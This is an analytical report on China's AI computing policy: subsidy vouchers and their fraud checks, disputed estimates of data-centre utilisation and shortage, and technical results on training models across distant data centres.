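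If every customer in Hohhot's scheme spends its whole refund on more computing, the 50 million yuan adds 2.8 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 320 chips or 0.08 percent of capacity. If customers keep the refund and buy the same amount as before, the scheme adds no computing use. It can add more than 320 chips' worth only if the discount leads firms to buy computing they would otherwise have gone without. That is most likely for new users, who are also the least able to pay first and wait for a refund.

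Beijing E-Town (2026) describes slow payment and complicated applications as long-standing problems. In July it launched a platform that deducts its model vouchers, worth up to 65 percent, at purchase. It also promised to speed up computing vouchers, which are a separate scheme.

### False contracts and idle rentals

A refund based on contracts is open to fraud. A data centre could sign a 1-million-yuan contract with a firm that has the same owner, return the firm's payment and collect 300,000 yuan from the city without running any jobs, so most schemes require an unrelated supplier. Under Beijing's strict test, the two sides can have no direct or indirect shareholding in each other, no directors or executives in common, and no agreement to share revenue or risk. The contract price also has to be in line with the market.

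Unrelated companies can still collude, so Shanghai also checks whether the rented computing power was used. Applicants for computing vouchers submit an auditor's report and a list of jobs with start and end times, which reviewers can compare with the original computer logs. The city's sample form shows 128 Nvidia A800 chips rented for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, of which the customer used 10,190, or 88 percent. These checks would expose a customer who left rented chips idle, but not one who kept them busy with pointless work.

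Jiangxi can recover money from applicants who submit false documents or claim twice, and bar them from the scheme. We can infer from these rules which frauds officials feared, but not how common they are. Larger subsidies also increase the risk of fraud, because a firm that pays 70 percent of the bill has a good reason to refuse an inflated price, while a fully subsidized firm has almost none. Beijing limits total support from all levels of government to 50 percent of a contract's approved computing cost.

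The checks also burden honest firms. An audit and a full set of logs are easy to justify for a refund of several million yuan, but may not be worth the trouble for one of 30,000 yuan. Shanghai partly solves this by letting suppliers apply for their customers through the city's dispatch platform.

### What the rules steer buyers towards

That arrangement also gives suppliers a reason to join the platform. Hunan requires them to connect, although customers can still sign contracts outside the platform if they register those contracts. In Hohhot the vouchers are for purchases on the Horinger platform, which has been linked to the national monitoring and dispatch platform since July 2025, according to China Daily's *2025 Green Computing Power (AI) Conference held in Hohhot* (2025). Local governments can therefore use a fairly small subsidy to make more capacity visible on these platforms.

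The vouchers favor Chinese chips less strongly than official targets might suggest. Shanghai wants more than 70 percent of its AI computing to be under domestic control by 2027, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025). Yet the sample forms for its 2026 vouchers list Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, so customers can apparently claim for any of them. Beijing's innovation voucher encourages suppliers to use domestic chips and software. Its larger scheme does not cover equipment that national authorities consider a security risk or advise against. That clause names no chips, but the city could use it to exclude foreign ones if the national advice changed. Hunan's voucher also covers the cost of adapting programs to Chinese chips, which is an obstacle to using them.

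The voucher rules give customers little reason to send work to western data centres. Shanghai, Beijing and Hunan pay for computing but not for network services, so a customer who chooses a distant data centre gets no help with the cost of moving data. None of the three pays more for using chips that would otherwise be idle. A voucher spent on scarce chips mainly changes which customer gets them.

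Hubei's September 2026 plan would raise its subsidy and extend it to models and tokens. This continues a shift towards subsidising finished AI services, for which the model provider decides where the work runs.

Vouchers do not change who owns or controls the chips. The government helps a customer pay but gains no right to assign the supplier's capacity. Even Beijing's most generous track would not finance much large-scale training. An institute that received the maximum subsidy of 30 million yuan, at a rate of 50 percent, could buy 60 million yuan of computing. At 18 yuan per chip-hour, that would rent a cluster of 10,000 chips for about two weeks.

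## Whether idle data centres are being put to use

Estimates of how much of China's AI computing capacity is in use range from under 20 percent to nearly 100 percent. Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things, so several of the estimates can be true.

### Four ways to measure utilisation

Suppose a data centre has room for 10,000 accelerators. The owner has installed 8,000, and customers rent 70 percent of those. The rented chips are busy 40 percent of the time, so on average 2,240 are working, or about 22 percent of what the building could hold. Those working chips run at half their nominal speed because data often reaches them too slowly.

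| Measure | Share at this step | What remains of 10,000 chips | Share of the building's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | 80% | 8,000 installed | 80% |
| Chips rented | 70% | 5,600 rented | 56% |
| Chip-hours busy | 40% | 2,240 working on average | 22% |
| Arithmetic efficiency | 50% | Output of 1,120 chips at full speed | 11% |

Depending on the measure, an owner seeking investors could call this centre 80 percent full and a journalist could call it 78 percent idle. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports that Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, wants the industry to judge centres by effective use, because a rented chip may not be completing any productive task. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) lists five measures in use, including whether installed machines are switched on and whether the computing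 brings in paying orders.

How much of the wasted capacity the network could use depends on where the waste occurs. In the example, the unused potential equals 7,760 chips. Of these, 2,000 are empty spaces in racks, where no platform can send a job. Another 3,360 are idle chips that customers have rented and may want to keep ready. The remaining 2,400 chips have no customer, and a marketplace or dispatch platform could fill these most easily. The official capacity total excludes the empty racks.

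### The glut of 2023 to 2025

Data centre construction took off in 2023, when companies rushed to stockpile AI chips after the release of GPT-4. Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* counts more than 500 new projects announced between late 2023 and early 2024. They were meant mainly to rent clusters to companies that trained their own models, but that market soon shrank. Of the 144 companies that registered to develop large language models in 2024, only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training a year later. DeepSeek's R1, a cheap and capable open model, gave the others a good reason to adapt an existing model instead.

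In September 2024, before R1's release, Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cited Chinese media investigations that found too much capacity, overestimated demand and operators who lacked the skills for complex AI work.

The best-known figure for the glut is that up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. Caiwei Chen popularised it in an investigation for MIT Technology Review, which AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises. Chen's sources included contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company, but the 80 percent came from Chinese news outlets. It was an upper limit for new facilities, some of which had had little time to find customers.

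By July 2026 a much broader claim was circulating. According to Guancha, a JPMorgan report said that up to 80 percent of all Chinese data centres may be idle. Guancha objects that this mixes AI centres with ordinary ones. Electricity use also casts doubt on the figure. *绿色算力发展研究报告：2026年我国日均词元调用量约140万亿* (Wen, 2026) reports that China's computing facilities used 170 billion kWh in 2025, which is an average of 19.4 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centre capacity at just over 24 gigawatts. If 80 percent of that were empty, the rest could hardly draw more than 5 or 6 gigawatts. Counts of Chinese capacity vary enormously, but the gap is too wide for the 80 percent claim to be plausible. This comparison reveals little about how many AI chips are idle, because ordinary servers use much of the electricity and idle chips draw power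 too.

In July 2025, four sources told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30 percent. Reuters did not say whether this meant racks filled, capacity rented or chips in use. The cancellation of more than 100 projects is better documented, but it is evidence of what investors expected and doesn't measure how busy the finished centres were.

CAICT's estimate for 2025 is more useful because it is measured in chip-hours. Data centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours that year and customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent, according to *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026). This is the closest thing to an official utilisation rate, though it is unclear whether "used" means that the chips were rented or that they were running.

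The estimate also seems to leave out a large part of the country's chips. Its supply of 3.8 billion chip-hours is equivalent to 434,000 chips available for a year. The official total for June 2025 is equivalent to 800,000 H100s, and the actual chip count was probably higher, since many Chinese accelerators are slower than an H100. CAICT therefore probably covered about half or less of the national stock. If it left out chips that the big internet companies keep for themselves, the true average could be well above 36.8 percent. For example, if CAICT covered half the stock and the other half ran at 80 percent, the average would be 58 percent.

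### The shortage of 2026

A year after the Reuters report, China's largest buyers were complaining of a chip shortage. Tencent's capital spending rose only 3 percent in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, short of its target. Its president, Martin Lau, said the company wanted to buy chips but for a long time could not, China Securities Journal reports. Tencent's Tang Daosheng said no chip maker he dealt with had enough production capacity to meet demand.

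Other companies had similar trouble. Moonshot AI stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot on 19 July 2026, days after launching its K3 model, because requests were close to the limit of its clusters (Lü (2026), in *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”*). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost none of the cards in the company's cloud were idle. A new cluster of 100,000 chips that opened that summer ran at full load in its first week, according to 证券时报.

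Yet low estimates of utilisation kept appearing. Xia Lixue of Infinigence put the average for AI computing centres at under 60 percent. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang Yunji said that, apart from foundation model developers, few customers use their GPUs more than 20 percent of the time in a single line of business. He compared this to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, put average GPU utilisation at under 30 percent, and a research institute at the server maker Inspur also estimated about 30 percent.

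Fang's figure and Alibaba's can both be true. A cloud company could rent out every chip to customers like the ones Fang describes, and each chip would still be in use only a fifth of the time. Wu may well have meant that Alibaba had no chips left to rent.

Zhang's 30 percent reflects how fast the chips run as well as how fully they are loaded. 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) gives the formula, which multiplies nominal capacity by 0.6 for speed and by 0.5 for load. By these numbers, half the capacity lacks work, and another 20 percent of the total is lost because working chips run below their rated speed. Better software would recover some of that 20 percent without new customers. The article counts both losses as idleness when it concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is idle.

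Nearly everyone quoted here has a commercial interest in what they said. Infinigence makes software that combines different kinds of chip, and Jiuzhang Yunji charges by the computing a customer uses, so both can use low utilisation to promote their products. Tencent Cloud competes with the small centres that Zhang criticised, and Lau was explaining to investors why Tencent had underspent. These interests don't make the figures false, and the complaints about shortage are more credible because Moonshot turned away paying customers, which a company would not normally do if it had the capacity to serve them.

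Company accounts are less open to this suspicion. Sinnet, a listed data-centre and cloud company, added 26,000 racks in 2025, more than in any previous year, but filled only about 60 percent of all its racks and lost 759 million yuan, according to 科技四少. Everlyn and colleagues, who sell a building-by-building database, also find high vacancy and fierce price competition alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all delivered data-centre capacity in China.

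One argument for the shortage mistakenly uses a forecast of supply as an estimate of demand. Guo (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, compares an estimated demand of 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026 with the June capacity of 2,185 and finds a gap of about 17 percent. But according to ScienceNet's summary (2026), a report by IDC and Inspur gives the same number as a forecast of China's capacity in 2026. Capacity had already passed that number by the end of September, when it was 2,592 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026).

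Guo also contrasts China's 36.8 percent with a vacancy rate of about 1 percent in North America. That comparison fails too, because the North American figure measures data-centre space and the Chinese one measures chip-hours. A data centre can be fully let while its tenants' chips are idle.

### Why idle chips do not end the shortage

Most of the spare capacity is the wrong kind for the companies that need more. Guo's breakdown by size, which draws on CAICT, Inspur and MIIT data, shows that the market is uneven.

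| Size of centre | Utilisation | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks filled; servers 25–40% used | Six to eight years to recover the investment |
| Around 1,000 chips, leading projects | 60–85% | Very profitable |
| Around 1,000 chips, most state-owned or western projects | 25–45% | Long-running losses |
| Under 500 chips | Not stated | Price war; most lose money |

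Whether a centre is used depends as much on its make of chip as on its size. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are essentially full, with new capacity booked in advance, while most centres with lesser-known chips stand idle. This seems to conflict with the 25 to 40 percent utilisation figure for servers in the largest clusters, many of which presumably use Nvidia or Ascend chips. Again, the most likely explanation is that "full" refers to bookings rather than actual use. Dispatch can send a customer to a centre with lesser-known chips, but someone still has to adapt the customer's program to run on them.

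The most advanced laboratories have even stricter requirements, which an idle 500-chip centre in a small city cannot meet. Chinese practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's accelerators are about two generations behind the leading international chips, and that training frontier models still relies largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in data centres abroad (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

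Some data halls are empty because of the chip shortage. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Local governments can construct a data centre far more easily than they can equip it. At one western site, the owners of a new hall for 100,000 Chinese chips had filled less than 20 percent of its racks, and more customers would not help much until the chips arrived.

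The network is better suited to fixing the geographic mismatch between capacity and demand. Guo cites estimates that western China has 32.6 percent of the country's AI capacity but about 11 percent of the demand, while the east has 55.9 percent of the capacity and 74 percent of the demand. Sending training, fine-tuning and other slow jobs west would narrow the gap. The network could also help with timing. Zheng points out that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, and that there are no off-peak prices to spread the load. A platform with such prices could move a video-rendering job to the middle of the night.

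Small clusters can still be useful, but many lack the competent operators they need. Guancha notes that a 1,000-chip cluster with slow internal connections and crude scheduling may do less useful work than a well-tuned 200-chip cluster. Guo compares many local centres to property developments, whose owners build a hall and wait for tenants, while customers increasingly want someone to optimise their programs and fix faults. CAICT's 2025 study of AI infrastructure also identifies centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms as those that most need to become more useful.

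Local officials had little reason to avoid these mistakes. According to 赛格大道, their superiors judge them on investment, racks and PFLOPS, whereas a company judges a centre by chip-hours sold and the cost of producing tokens. A centre that fails commercially can therefore still count as a success for the officials who approved it.

Underused data centres can lose a lot of money. Guancha describes a western centre built for about 1,000 chips, where less than half the racks were filled and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used. Running it cost over 30 million yuan a year. If it was designed for exactly 1,000 chips, it delivered at most 1.3 million chip-hours of use a year, at a cost of at least 23 yuan each. Jiuzhang Yunji sells a chip-hour at retail for 18 yuan. The same spending would come to 3.4 yuan per chip-hour if all 8.76 million possible chip-hours were used, though a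 full centre would also use more power.

Sixth Tone suggests that idle centres could turn out like the "dark fibre" of the 1990s, the unused American cables that later carried the modern internet. That is plausible for the buildings and their power connections, but chips lose value faster than cables. 科技四少 warns that AI equipment may soon be obsolete within two years, though Guo reports that some high-end cards still fetch 70 percent of their original price after five years. Probably only the owners of popular chips can afford to wait for demand.

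### Growth in demand as a rival explanation

Even if more chips are busy now than in 2025, the network may have contributed little to the increase, because demand for AI has also grown. People and programs in China used about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. The NDA's figures, which CAICT reproduces, put daily use at 100 trillion tokens at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, over 1,000 times the early 2024 level.

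A rough calculation shows how much computing this takes. Suppose the average model uses 30 billion parameters for each token. It needs about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion per token:

$$\frac{140 \times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens} \times 60 \times 10^{9}\ \text{operations}}{86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 97\ \text{EFLOPS}$$

At full nominal speed, processing these tokens would occupy 97 EFLOPS, or 5 percent of the official capacity in March 2026. But chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reached 10 percent of their nominal speed, the same tokens would occupy 970 EFLOPS, or about half the country's capacity, and at 20 percent about a quarter. By the same method, token processing in early 2024 would have occupied less than 1 EFLOPS.

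The size of the average model is a guess, and data centres abroad probably serve some of the tokens. Still, inference went from using almost none of China's computing capacity to using a substantial share of it in two years. That demand would have put many idle chips to use even without a government platform.

Demand also seems to be growing faster than supply. Token use grew by at least 40 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while capacity grew by 18 percent. Xie Rendong of Tencent's financial cloud business said in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, according to Yicai Global, but Tencent sells computing and the report doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

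It is hard to establish whether average utilisation has risen. Xia's "under 60 percent" in 2026 is roughly double Reuters' 20 to 30 percent in 2025, but Zhang's figure from the same month as Xia's is under 30 percent, and no two of the three sources are known to have used the same measure. The shortage makes a rise likely at well-run centres with popular chips. There is much less evidence of a rise at the weaker centres, which the network is supposed to help most.

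### How to test the network's effect

Only about 7 percent of national capacity was open to dispatch at the end of 2025, which limits what the network could have achieved by then. If platforms had raised the use of that capacity from 30 to 60 percent, the national average would have risen by 2 percentage points. Even taking it from idle to full use would have added only 7 points. Vouchers are also too small to raise the average much. Stricter screening of new projects could raise it without dispatching any jobs, by slowing the growth of idle capacity.

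To isolate the network's effect, a researcher would compare how busy connected and unconnected centres were before and after the connected ones joined. Suppose connected centres went from 30 to 50 percent busy while similar unconnected ones went from 30 to 45 percent. Growing demand would explain 15 points of the increase, and joining would explain at most the other 5.

A comparison of connected and unconnected centres would have to count a centre as connected only if it can receive orders or jobs through the network, since monitoring alone brings in no customers. The two groups would also need similar chips, cluster sizes and locations. Centres with many idle chips have the most reason to join, and some of them would have become busier anyway as demand grew.

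A harder problem is that a platform may move jobs between centres without increasing total use. If it sends a job to a connected centre in Gansu that would otherwise have gone to an unconnected one in Henan, the gap in use between connected and unconnected centres widens, but the country uses no more chips. So the researcher would also have to look at total chip-hours, or ask customers what they would have done without the platform.

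MIIT's platform spread gradually, so for about a year some provinces had access and others did not. Comparing them could help show whether the platform brings idle data centres into use. The comparison would work best with the date each centre began taking orders rather than the date its province joined.

Official accounts of the network's progress have focused on its size. CGTN's (2026) report on the Digital China Summit in April gives the share of capacity on the national platform but no utilisation rate for centres on or off it. At the summit, NDA head Liu Liehong said computing infrastructure was moving from expansion towards greater efficiency. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China says the network's purpose is to send work to underused data centres. This is a fair reading of the five-year plan but does not measure the result.

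Guo, writing in October 2026, says the linking of AI centres is at an early stage and expects it to even out busy and idle periods in future. Guo adds that Alibaba Cloud, the data-centre company GDS and the three carriers already dispatch work among their own sites. This internal dispatch could make their chips busier whether or not they join a government platform, so a fair test of the platforms would have to separate their effect from that of internal dispatch.

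MIIT and the NDA are best placed to run one. If their platforms collect hourly readings like those Xiamen requires, the two agencies could publish busy chip-hours for each group of centres, along with the number of chip-hours that came through the platforms.

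## Whether distant data centres can train one model together

A few distant data centres can train one model together if each is large and the software limits how much data they exchange. The biggest published Chinese run joined nine clusters with 10,112 chips for 33 days. Most of the other results come from tests with two or three sites and at most 1,024 chips. All of these runs are technical aggregation, not dispatch.

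China has a particular reason to try training models across distant data centres. Fang Lei of Jiuzhang Yunji told China Securities Journal that the limits of Chinese chips make it hard to reach the necessary scale at a single site, but that connecting scattered sites could support large-scale training. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave similar motives in *广域长距离高性能传输技术研究与讨论*, writing that export controls restrict the supply of high-end GPUs to any one centre and that local governments have spread their clusters across the country.

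### What the sites have to exchange

A training run has many steps, and in each one the chips process a batch of data and update the model's parameters. The simplest way to use two sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. The sites have to combine their updates, or the two copies would soon differ.

An update contains one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model. The time to exchange it is the size of the update divided by the bandwidth of the link:

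$$t = \frac{S}{B}$$

For a model with a trillion parameters and 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, $S$ is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The exchange takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits per second and 40 seconds at 400. The table shows the share of time the chips would spend waiting if each step took 20 seconds to compute and the chips did no work during the exchange.

| Link | Exchange time | Waiting, exchange every step | Waiting, exchange every 100 steps |
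|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 s | 89% | 7% |
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 s | 67% | 2% |
| 3,200 gigabits per second | 5 s | 20% | 0.2% |

A dispatched job needs nothing like this, because a slow link delays only the start and the end.

The formula leaves out latency, which is negligible in a single transfer lasting 40 seconds. But training software often splits an exchange into many small messages and waits for replies, so the delays add up. According to *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), these delays significantly reduce GPU use even over tens to hundreds of kilometres.

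Sites can also divide the model itself. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work of each layer and exchange results after each layer. This creates far too much traffic for a long link, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside one server. In pipeline parallelism, one site holds the early layers of the model and another holds the later ones. The first site passes its intermediate results forward, and the second sends corrections back. *CrossPipe* (2025) concludes that pipeline parallelism is the most feasible way to train across data centres.

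In a pipeline, a late delivery leaves the next site idle, and the gap can spread to later batches. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduced these gaps by letting the early layers run further ahead before they need results from the later layers. The team tested the method on 64 Huawei Ascend 910B chips in three centres, connected over 120 km by links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second. It cut the share of idle time by up to 79 percent, but each training step became only about 9 percent faster, because idle time had been a small part of the step. Running further ahead also takes more memory, which limits how much delay the method can hide.

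### Tests on very fast links

China Telecom has run the largest tests that keep the sites tightly coupled. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* describes one between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing. Another used 120 km of fibre, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with the same distance and number of chips, probably the same test or a continuation of it. Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, describes a much smaller test over 2,000 km in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (2025), a white paper on cross-regional training.

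| Test | Length of fibre | Chips | Parameters | Speed compared with one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, Beijing-Tianjin | 500 km | 1,024 | 177 billion | 97–99% |
| China Telecom, 120 km | 120 km | 1,024 | 175 billion | 95–97% |
| GeoPipe | 120 km | 64 | 13 and 72 billion | No single-site comparison |
| Purple Mountain Laboratories | 2,000 km | 24 | 101 billion | 89–98% |

The Beijing-Tianjin result fits the formula. The link carried 3.2 terabits per second, so a 16-bit update for 177 billion parameters would take about 0.9 seconds. If a step took 30 seconds, exchanging a full update after each one would add about 3 percent to the training time. China Telecom combined data and pipeline parallelism, so the real traffic was different, but the result shows that two sites can perform almost like one if the link between them is fast enough.

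Such a link needs a lot of capacity, but the chips' network connections inside the centres totalled 102.4 terabits per second, 32 times the capacity of the long-distance link. The 500 km is the length of a fibre loop, and Wuqing and Yinghai are much closer together than that. The test therefore reproduced the delay of a long route but not the practical difficulties of running equipment in two distant provinces.

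China Telecom calls the 500 km test a "pilot commercial deployment", and Lei and colleagues call theirs the first production deployment of training across data centres. Neither the announcement nor the paper's abstract mentions a paying customer or a finished model, so both projects are better treated as large demonstrations on real fibre.

At a trade show in Shanghai in June 2026, Huawei said that its lossless optical network kept efficiency above 98 percent when a cluster was spread over a distance, according to China Securities Journal. This claim is harder to assess because the report does not give the distance, the number of chips or the model. Huawei employees co-wrote the 120 km study, which found a loss of 3 percent, and GeoPipe ran on the same kind of network. The claim is therefore plausible for two well-connected centres in one region. It has much less support for training between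 the hubs, which Liang and colleagues put more than 1,000 km apart.

### The 2,000-kilometre claim

The best-known Chinese claim about long-distance training is that data centres pooled over 2,000 km could reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre with the same computing power. Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025) attributes it to Liu Yunjie, chief scientist of the Future Network Test Facility. The facility, a research network that reaches 40 cities over more than 55,000 km of optical links, passed its national acceptance review on 3 December 2025.

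This figure probably comes from Purple Mountain Laboratories' test, because the test's best result was 97.95 percent over the same distance. The match is uncertain because Liu spoke of steps lasting 16 seconds, while those in the white paper lasted at least 54 seconds.

The test used 24 Nvidia H20 chips and an enlarged version of Mixtral, an open model. A training step took 60.7 seconds at one site and 68.4 seconds when a pipeline ran across two sites, or 89 percent of the single-site speed. Letting the chips compute while data was in transit cut the two-site step to 64.4 seconds, or 94 percent of the single-site speed.

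The researchers reached 98 percent through a different change, raising the number of examples in each step from 30 to 128. A step then took 210.4 seconds at one site and 214.8 across two. The second site still added about 4 seconds, but the step was now more than three times as long. This is a legitimate way to hide delay, but only up to a point, because the model eventually learns less from each example as batches grow.

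Reserved capacity mattered more than distance. When the researchers added competing traffic to the link, the step took 171 seconds instead of 68. With a "deterministic" network, which guarantees bandwidth and timing for chosen traffic, it took 70 seconds. In the facility's own demonstration, a reserved channel kept its 50 gigabits per second under competing traffic, while an ordinary one fell from 42 to below 1.

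Twenty-four chips are far too few to train a large model from scratch. At the test's highest speed, about 9,800 tokens per second, they would take seven and a half years to process the 2.3 trillion tokens used in the 33-day run. But the test was about the right size for adapting existing models, which Purple Mountain Laboratories wants to help companies do. The lab says this usually takes a few dozen chips.

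Traffic in a larger pipeline would depend on how much data passes through the model, not on the number of parameters. The standard Mixtral represents each token as 4,096 numbers between layers, so at 16 bits each, a step with 30 examples would send about 4 gigabytes in each direction. That averages about 0.5 gigabits per second over a minute. With 10,000 chips working at the same speed per chip, the estimate rises to about 220 gigabits per second. A 400-gigabit link could carry that, but nobody appears to have published a test of such a pipeline over 2,000 km, where every delay and fault would affect thousands of chips.

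### What exchanging less often does to the model

Researchers can avoid the need for very fast links by exchanging updates less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works as follows, as Li, Chen and colleagues explain in *Di-PS* (2026):

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, for example 64.
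3. Each site calculates the difference between its new copy and the one it started with.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

Sites that exchange data every 64 steps send about a 64th as much as they would if they exchanged it after every step. But because each site trains its copy of the model on its own data, the copies can diverge, and their average can be worse than any one of them.

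Li and colleagues measured this with a 1-billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters. Intervals of 64 and 128 steps gave similar results. Longer intervals, up to 2,048 steps, slowed learning and produced a worse model. An interval of 100 steps in the trillion-parameter example would fall within the range that worked, but the model tested was a thousand times smaller, so the result is weak evidence for a model of that size.

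The researchers also trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 16 emulated clusters and compared three methods. Their own system, Di-PS, builds on DiLoCo. It lets each cluster send its update without waiting for the slowest cluster, and it rejects updates that look abnormal.

| Test of the finished model | Exchange every step | DiLoCo | Di-PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.1 |
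| DROP (reading comprehension) | 70.3 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 69.4 | 68.4 | 72.6 |

DiLoCo lost between 1 and 6 points. Di-PS lost 1 or 2 points on two tests and gained 3 on the other, so its loss in quality was small and may be partly due to chance. The loss seems tolerable, but a company competing to build the best model might still prefer to train at a single site.

Sites can also shrink each update. In a simulation, Reddy (*A Link Budget for Learning*, 2026) found that 5 bits per number were enough for a small task, which tripled the number of updates a 1,000 km link could carry. At 400 gigabits per second, the exchange for a trillion parameters would take about 12.5 seconds instead of 40. The link could also be down for 2 percent of the exchanges.

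Errors in certain bits are more dangerous than missing updates. Reddy's scheme includes a few bits that set the scale of the other numbers. In a test with a 70-million-parameter language model, errors in one in a million of these bits ended the run. The models tested were tiny by current standards, so the 5-bit result may not hold for a large one.

### The 33-day run on nine clusters

The Di-PS production run is the best evidence that sites can train a large model together without special links. Researchers mainly from the National University of Defense Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2.3 trillion tokens. They used clusters of 448 to 2,176 chips, joined by ordinary network connections of 10 to 25 gigabits per second.

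Each cluster trained its own copy and exchanged updates about every two hours through 16 ordinary servers, which stored the shared model. At 16 bits per parameter an update is 200 gigabytes, so by the formula a transfer should take 64 to 160 seconds. Uploads averaged 60 to 195 seconds, depending on the cluster. Updating the shared model took another 110 seconds and downloading it took up to 135, so the slowest clusters spent about 440 seconds on each exchange, or 6 percent of two hours.

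Li and colleagues do not give the distances between the clusters. With so few exchanges, distance would hardly matter, because even 3,000 km adds only about 15 milliseconds to a transfer that lasts minutes. A longer link would still have to provide 10 to 25 gigabits per second reliably.

Separate copies also made the run more robust, because when one cluster failed, the others kept training. The clusters had 41 failures in 33 days, 31 of them in one newly built cluster. A typical recovery took between 40 minutes and two and a half hours, and all recoveries together took about 49 hours. If every failure had stopped all nine clusters, as it would in a simple pipeline across sites, the run would have lost about 6 percent of its time.

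The finished model scored higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven published tests and roughly matched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Both were respectable models in 2024 but are well behind the best of 2026. No identical model was trained at one site, so the comparison does not show how much the infrequent exchanges reduced quality at this scale.

The run took an estimated 1.4 × 10^24 operations, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, about 27 times as many. The Chinese run therefore counts as production work, but it was not a frontier training run even by the standards of two years earlier.

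Li and colleagues argue that joining small clusters can be cheaper than building one large one. By their count, a single 10,000-chip network needs about 400 switches, while ten separate 1,000-chip networks need 240 in total. Smaller clusters are also easier to fill between big training runs, since more than 98 percent of language-model jobs need fewer than 100 chips.

### Peng Cheng Laboratory's linked centres

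Peng Cheng Laboratory also has a research project on connecting computing centres, called China Computing NET. Its published work offers more evidence of matching jobs to centres than of joint training. *Intelligence-Endogenous Management Platform for Computing and Network Convergence* (Hong, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), an early design that Gao Wen co-wrote, describes a central "brain" that collects information about computing nodes and decides where tasks should run. The team tested how well a prototype assigned small cloud-computing requests, using records from Microsoft Azure. The test did not involve training a model across centres.

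In June 2026, China Securities Journal reported that experts had approved the laboratory's demonstration project for long-distance fibre links. The project, which involves telecom carriers and cable makers, aims to connect centres directly with high-capacity fibre, combine different types of fibre in one cable and join cables with little loss of signal. These improvements would help joint training, but the approval concerned a transmission system and doesn't show how well two centres would train a model over it.

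### Mixed chips in one job

Because China's data centres use a mix of chips, a joint training run may have to train one model on different kinds of chips, and the slowest can hold up the rest even when the link between sites is fast. If one site takes 20 seconds for a step and another takes 30, the faster site is idle for a third of the time.

The software differences that make it hard to move a program between makers' chips matter even more when those chips have to work together. *H2*, a paper on training with more than 1,000 chips from different makers, names communication libraries as one obstacle, because two makers' chips may have no common way to exchange results directly. Differences in rounding can also make it hard to tell whether a problem comes from the model or the hardware.

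Engineers can reduce the waiting by giving slower chips less work, such as fewer layers in a pipeline. Purple Mountain Laboratories added four cards from the Chinese maker Iluvatar to its 24 H20s and ran the job across 2,000 km. On average, each card did 95 percent as much work as an H20 had done at a single site. The additional cards increased the number of cards by 17 percent and the output by 11 percent. The gain is useful, but engineers would have to repeat the tuning for each new combination of chips and models.

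Keeping each make of chip in its own cluster is simpler. Each cluster then trains a full copy of the model with its usual software, and only the parameters pass between chips of different makes. This arrangement let the nine clusters in the Di-PS run work together even though they differed in speed per chip and in network design. In smaller tests, Di-PS was 1.3 to 4.7 times as fast as the version of DiLoCo that waits for every cluster.

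In early experiments with this method, when one cluster was more than 100 times slower than another, its updates arrived so late that the system kept rejecting them. The slow cluster appeared busy but contributed nothing to the model. An owner of old or little-known chips could therefore join a run and report high utilisation while wasting electricity.

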